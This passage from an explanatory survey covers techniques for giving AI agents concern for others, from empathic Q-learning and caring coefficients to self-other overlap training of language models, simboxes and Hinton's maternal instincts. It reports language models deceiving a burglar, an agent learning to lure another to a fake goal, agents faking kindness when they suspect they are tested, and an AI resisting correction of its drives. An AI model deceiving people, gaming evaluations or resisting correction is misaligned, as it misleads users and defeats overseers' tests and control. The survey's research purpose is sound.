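The weight has to exceed a fifth of what a trip brings in, so tests on poor ground would not show how the forager behaves on rich ground. High stakes outweighed concern for others in Brennan and colleagues' fixed-weight agents for the same reason. The designer could set a limit on injuries instead, but a forager with a limit of zero would have to stop work wherever it couldn't rule out an accident.

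The designer can also put the same term in the selection criterion, but this may favour foragers that hide the injuries. A term in the lifetime reward gives the learner a signal after every injury. But if the term's weight is heritable and selection still depends only on food, selection will remove the weight. Suppose 1% of foragers inherit a weight too low to keep them out of the nest, and each forager leaves offspring in proportion to the food it collects. The careless foragers leave 1.25 times as many offspring as the careful ones, so they become the majority after 21 generations. To prevent this, the designer has to put the term in the selection criterion as well or stop its weight from mutating.

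### Imagining oneself in the other's place

A reward for avoiding injuries requires someone to list the injuries in advance. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) tried to avoid this by having the agent judge other beings' situations from its own experience. Their approach was loosely inspired by the golden rule, which is to treat others as you would like to be treated.

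Their agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward it will receive if it takes action a in situation s. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary situation in which the agent and the other being have swapped places, and rates it with the same estimate. The agent chooses its actions using a second estimate, which it trains to match

β · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s′ with places swapped, a′)

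Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, max picks the best next action a′, and γ discounts later rewards. β sets how selfish the agent is, from 0, where it considers only the other being, to 1, where it is an ordinary learner.

In one experiment, a robot shared a grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept working, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. The run ended if the robot was harmed, while a harmed cat was removed from the grid. An ordinary learner could therefore benefit from harming the cat, the only danger on the grid. Robots with a lower β harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

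In another experiment, a robot and a human could collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. The batteries were worth 5.4 points in total if the robot took all nine, and 7.4 if they were split five and four. The split was most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot collected fewer batteries than the human, who was moving at random.

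The method's main failure is that the agent applies its own standards to everyone. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that benefits from plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat. They suggest that agents may be more alike in what physically harms them than in what they like, and that an agent could share only negative rewards. Another remedy would be to let the other being signal when something has gone badly for it.

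Even for physical harm, the method relies on the agent being vulnerable, since the robot rated the cat's danger as bad only because collisions had ended its own runs. The experiments also made the robot's task much easier, because programmers hand-coded the procedure for swapping places, the robot knew where the cat was even when the cat was out of view, and it had only one other being to consider.

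### Counting other agents' future returns

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, judge others' situations by the others' own rewards. They use value functions, where V(s) is the total reward that some being can expect from situation s onward. The agent receives its ordinary reward, multiplied by α₁, until it finishes its task. If it finishes in situation s′, it receives

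α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where P(V) is the probability that V describes whoever acts next. The agent doesn't need to know how many others there are or what they can do, as long as it has reasonable probabilities for their value functions. The α's are "caring coefficients", which set how much the agent counts its own reward and everyone else's.

Most of their experiments took place in a world where agents collect materials, build a box in a factory and leave. The factory has only one key, and every step has a reward of −1. In one version, two agents acted at the same time, and the caring agent received a share of the other's reward at each step. With α₁ at 1, its behaviour depended on α₂ like this:

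| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its own reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so the caring agent returns it if it gives the other's reward a weight of more than 1/90. Letting the other agent go first lowers the caring agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the caring agent does this only if the weight is above 1, meaning it values the other's reward more than its own. With any weight between 1/90 and 1, the agent returns the key but doesn't let the other go first, so the designer doesn't need to set the weight precisely.

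Putting a very high weight on one individual can harm third parties. In one example, an agent's shortest path to an exit went through someone's garden, and walking through it upset the owner, a loss of 20 points. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also built a fence for a penalty of 50 points, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

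*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) found a related problem with giving others all the weight. Participants changed lanes near a self-driving car and rated how considerate it was. They generally found the car less considerate the more selfish it was, but they gave the lowest rating to a car that optimized only the human's reward. Once the human had merged, that car had no reason to change lanes itself and seemed to act at random. The paper concludes that people have to find a driver rational before they will see it as considerate.

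The designer also has to decide how to combine different beings' interests. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared three formulas in a world where each agent plays with a doll and leaves it for the next one. With a formula that added up everyone's expected returns, the first agent left the doll near most of the others. With one that counted only the worst-off, the first agent minimized the distance for whoever was furthest away. With one that penalized losses but gave no credit for gains, the first agent left the doll where it was, because moving it would have hurt one agent.

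All these formulas need estimates of others' welfare on comparable scales. If the other agent in the key experiment had recorded its rewards in units ten times as large, its loss would have shrunk from 90 to 9. The weight needed to get the key back would have risen to 0.11, even though the other agent's situation was the same. An agent may also avoid finishing its task if finishing brings a penalty for other agents' poor prospects. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen when finishing is always possible, every step has a negative reward and later rewards are not discounted. They also point out that the method could be misused to make an agent reduce others' welfare, which would require only a negative coefficient.

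### Preserving other agents' choices

An agent that doesn't know what others want could still help them keep their options open. More options are useful for most goals, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, here applied to someone else's goals. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers whose reward was the amount of choice available to another agent, the leader. They measured choice in three ways:

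discrete choice = number of situations the leader can reach within n steps

entropic choice = −Σ P(s) · log P(s), where P(s) is the probability that the leader is in situation s after n steps

immediate choice = −Σ π(a) · log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the leader takes action a next

A leader that is equally likely to move in any of four directions has an immediate choice of 2 bits, while one in a corridor with two equally likely moves has 1 bit. The helper learns to maximize the sum of the leader's present and future choice, with later steps discounted. When the helper uses entropic choice, it has to leave out variety that comes from its own movements, or it could raise its reward just by moving unpredictably.

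In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead stood on the switch, although they knew nothing about the apple. In a foraging game that required two agents to pick each apple together, the helper did about as well as one that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers and did better than helpers that received the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest they did better because how much choice the leader has changes at every step, whereas the leader is rarely caught, so the helper learns little from it. Singh and colleagues' thirst penalty worked for much the same reason.

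The main failure occurred when the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. The leader could get it alone, but some helpers with short horizons blocked the entrance to keep the leader out of a place with few options. A longer horizon solved the problem in this grid. In general, though, a designer who doesn't know someone's goal can't know how far ahead the helper must look.

Immediate choice also doesn't distinguish a lack of options from a firm intention. A leader that knows where it wants to go, and so takes one of four moves with 97% probability, has an immediate choice of about 0.24 bits, while a lost leader wandering at random has 2 bits. A helper that could influence the leader's state of mind would therefore have some reason to keep the leader undecided. Like Turner and colleagues' penalty, all three measures also don't register pain that leaves options intact.

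### Making representations of self and others overlap

Millidge hoped that an agent's ratings of its own situation might spill over to others if it represented the two alike. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to produce that likeness directly, with the aim of making language models less deceptive. Their method works as follows:

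1. The program gives the model a pair of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
2. At one chosen layer, the program records the network's internal activity for each prompt, A(self) and A(other).
3. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to reduce the mean squared difference between A(self) and A(other).

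In the test scenario, the model was in a house with Bob, and its goal was to steal an expensive item and keep others from stealing it. Bob asked which room the expensive item was in. Carauleanu and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it pointed Bob to the room with a cheap item. They also tried telling the models to be honest, and tested the trained models on a treasure hunt that the training prompts did not cover.

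| Model | Deceptive before training | When told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100%, 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100%, 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6%, 0% |

The reductions are large, and general ability fell only slightly in the two larger models. The smallest model hardly improved on the treasure hunt, so what it learned was quite specific. Its starting rate also ranged from 40% to 86% when the experimenters changed the burglar's name or reworded parts of the scenario. An earlier abstract, also titled *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gives its rates as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after.

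It is less certain that overlap caused the improvement. In Gemma, deception fell by 91 points, but the original measure of overlap across the network's layers did not change. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured a different set of layers, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. This fits their explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if they had chosen those layers in advance.

Less deception doesn't necessarily mean more concern. If a model were suggesting a room to itself, it would name the one with the expensive item, so a model that treats Bob like itself will name that room too. That answer is honest, but it helps a burglar, and someone concerned about the homeowner might have lied. Treating others like oneself also goes wrong when their needs differ, as with Bussmann and colleagues' robot. A more direct test of concern would be to give Bob an allergy that the model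 doesn't share and see whether it still recommended what it would choose for itself. The trained models could probably tell Bob's situation from their own. When Carauleanu and colleagues asked where Bob believed an object was, two of the models always answered correctly and the third did 95% of the time.

A second experiment shows even more clearly that an agent can be honest without being concerned for others. Two simulated agents moved around a space with a real goal and a fake one. The blue agent knew which was which. The red agent didn't, and tended to follow blue. Blue earned extra reward when red was close to the fake goal, so it learned to lead red there. Carauleanu and colleagues then trained blue's internal activity to be the same whether red was nearby or out of range. Blue stopped luring red and moved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

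Here, overlap amounts to ignoring the other agent. An agent that behaves as if nobody is near won't set a trap for anyone, but it won't step aside for anyone or rescue them either. This also explains why the amount of overlap could distinguish deceptive agents from honest ones with 94% to 100% accuracy, since blue has to respond to red's position to lure it. That result is useful for detecting deception, but to produce concern, training would have to preserve the agent's response to others and change it only from harming them to helping them.

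Some overlap may also develop without special training. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad and found that they used some of the same activity patterns for their own distress and their partner's. These patterns appeared when the two players depended on each other and the network was a suitable size. Wyrick argues that a network with too much capacity can memorize each situation separately instead of forming shared patterns. If so, such overlap may be hardest to obtain in large models, where designers most want it.

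Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and propose testing the method on models that conceal their intentions over long periods. This would also show whether the trained models had become more honest in general or had mainly learned to answer questions about rooms.

### Raising altruists in a simulated world

A designer could also let the agent's drives develop in a world built to bring out altruism, as Cannell proposed in a 2022 post, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulated world sealed off from the real one. Empowerment is an agent's ability to affect what happens to it. Cannell would often settle for agents that increase other beings' empowerment, which is close to what Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers do.

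The agents would start out selfish, because a drive for their own empowerment helps them learn. They would also learn to predict what others want by living among them. A simple built-in detector would then locate this learned knowledge and connect it to the agent's own goals, much as Byrnes thinks the human genome does. Engineers could obtain the detector by raising some agents, finding the part of the network that represents other agents' welfare, and building a trimmed copy of it into the next generation. Concern for others would have replaced the selfish drive by adulthood.

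The simboxes would test whether this had worked. They could begin as text adventures and progress to detailed fantasy worlds, with magic in place of technology. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, a version of the post under its full title, proposes that panels of human judges score the agents' altruism. The most promising agents would face a final test, in which an agent that had won great power could either sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life or keep the power at their expense. The losers could also be revived and asked which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

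An agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to act kindly whatever its drives are. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 designs. Ten produce agents that care about others, 40 produce agents that are kind only while others could stop them, and the rest produce openly selfish agents. Ordinary tests remove the openly selfish designs, so one in five of the remaining designs is caring. The laboratory then tests whether agents will make a sacrifice for others when no one seems able to stop them from acting selfishly. If nine of the ten caring designs and four of the 40 opportunistic ones pass, caring designs make up 69% of those that pass. But if the agents guess that someone is judging them, all 40 opportunistic designs may pass, and the caring share would fall to 18%.

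To address this problem, Cannell would limit what the agents believe and know. An agent that expected a reward in the afterlife for good behaviour would be hard to judge, so the simulated cultures should either have no such belief or believe that the afterlife rewards something unrelated to altruism. The agents would know nothing about computers and would never learn their scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

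These precautions stop agents from learning from their scores within a lifetime, but the laboratory still selects the designs that score well. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently under test without knowing what a test was. Cannell proposes inspecting the agents' thoughts, which would help, but concedes that checking every important decision closely may take too many resources. Selection may still favour real concern if faking it consistently takes more effort than having it. This is more plausible for simple agents than for highly capable ones, which could fake concern with little effort.

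Judges would also need to know what to look for. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) followed AI agents through 120 sequences of increasingly difficult challenges. The actions the agents proposed and the assessments they gave when prompted revealed different aspects of how considerate they were. The agents paid more attention to other people as the challenges accumulated. But the study recorded only whether each kind of behaviour appeared, not whether it was appropriate. Judges scoring agents in a simbox would have to assess both.

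The proposal also fits poorly with how companies now build AI. Today's leading models learn from human writing, which contains much about computers, simulations and AI tests, while a simbox would need agents raised from the start on an invented world. Once a design had passed, its developers would train a new copy on real-world knowledge, and that copy could work out what the tests had been for. The evidence from the simbox would apply to the new copy only if the design reliably produced concern for others in whatever world the agent grew up in, which is what Cannell hopes the tests could establish.

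### The maternal instincts proposal

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made the much simpler suggestion that AI should have "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that people will not be able to keep a superintelligent system subservient permanently (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). As evidence for his alternative, he offered the only case he could cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother (Fortune, 2025).

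A baby can do this because its mother already has a drive to respond to it. The example shows that such drives can exist, but not how to give one to a machine. Shared genes favoured maternal care in animals but cannot do so in an AI system, so developers would have to produce the drive on purpose. They would need to decide who is in the system's care and what is good for them, and connect the answers to the system's own goals. The methods above are partial attempts at these steps.

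Hinton gave some indication of what the drive should aim at. According to a slide quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, AI should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". An AI mother with this aim might still leave people little say in their own lives. A baby can get fed by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Adults also make carefully considered plans, like the retired sailor's, which a devoted guardian might overrule to keep them safe.

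Hinton expects the instinct to last, since most caring AI mothers would not want to lose it "because they don't want us to die", as SaskToday quotes him. An agent that cares about people does have a reason to refuse the change, because it can foresee that they would be worse off if it stopped caring. But an agent with a badly aimed drive, such as a concern for people's smiles rather than their welfare, would resist correction for the same reason. Developers would therefore have to get the drive right before the agent could protect it. The argument also applies only to changes the agent can refuse, and later training can erode learned conduct without the agent's consent.

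Hinton also said, according to BetaKit, that only caring AIs would be able to protect people from rogue ones. The proposal therefore depends on the caring systems being at least as capable as the others. If concern makes a system slower or more expensive, as the detour does for the forager, developers would have to accept that disadvantage or regulators would have to impose it on everyone.

TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in April that Hinton had kept expanding on the idea, including in a Canadian radio interview in February, and was now calling for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", since people can fire an assistant but not their mother. The article was sceptical and compared the proposal to a parable. It also recalled a comparison Hinton made in Las Vegas, that a superintelligent AI could control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old with sweets. An AI far more capable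 than people could care for them or manipulate them, depending on the drive that Hinton wants researchers to learn how to build. Being unable to fire the AI also removes a safeguard if researchers get that drive wrong.

The methods differ most in what they leave for the designer to supply:

| Method | What the designer has to specify |
|---|---|
| Harm term in the selection criterion | Which harms count, their weight, and a way to detect them that agents can't fool |
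| Harm term in the lifetime reward | The same, plus a way to stop selection from removing the weight |
| Swapping places (Bussmann and colleagues) | Who the other being is, how to imagine the swap, and how selfish to be |
| Others' future returns (Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues) | Whose returns count, estimates of them on a common scale, and how to combine them |
| Preserving choices (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | Whose choices count, how to measure them, and how far ahead to look |
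| Self–other overlap (Carauleanu and colleagues) | Pairs of matching situations, and which layer of the network to train |
| Simboxes (Cannell) | The simulated worlds, a starting detector for others' welfare, and the judges' standards |
| Maternal instincts (Hinton) | Who is in the system's care, what is good for them, and how to create the drive |
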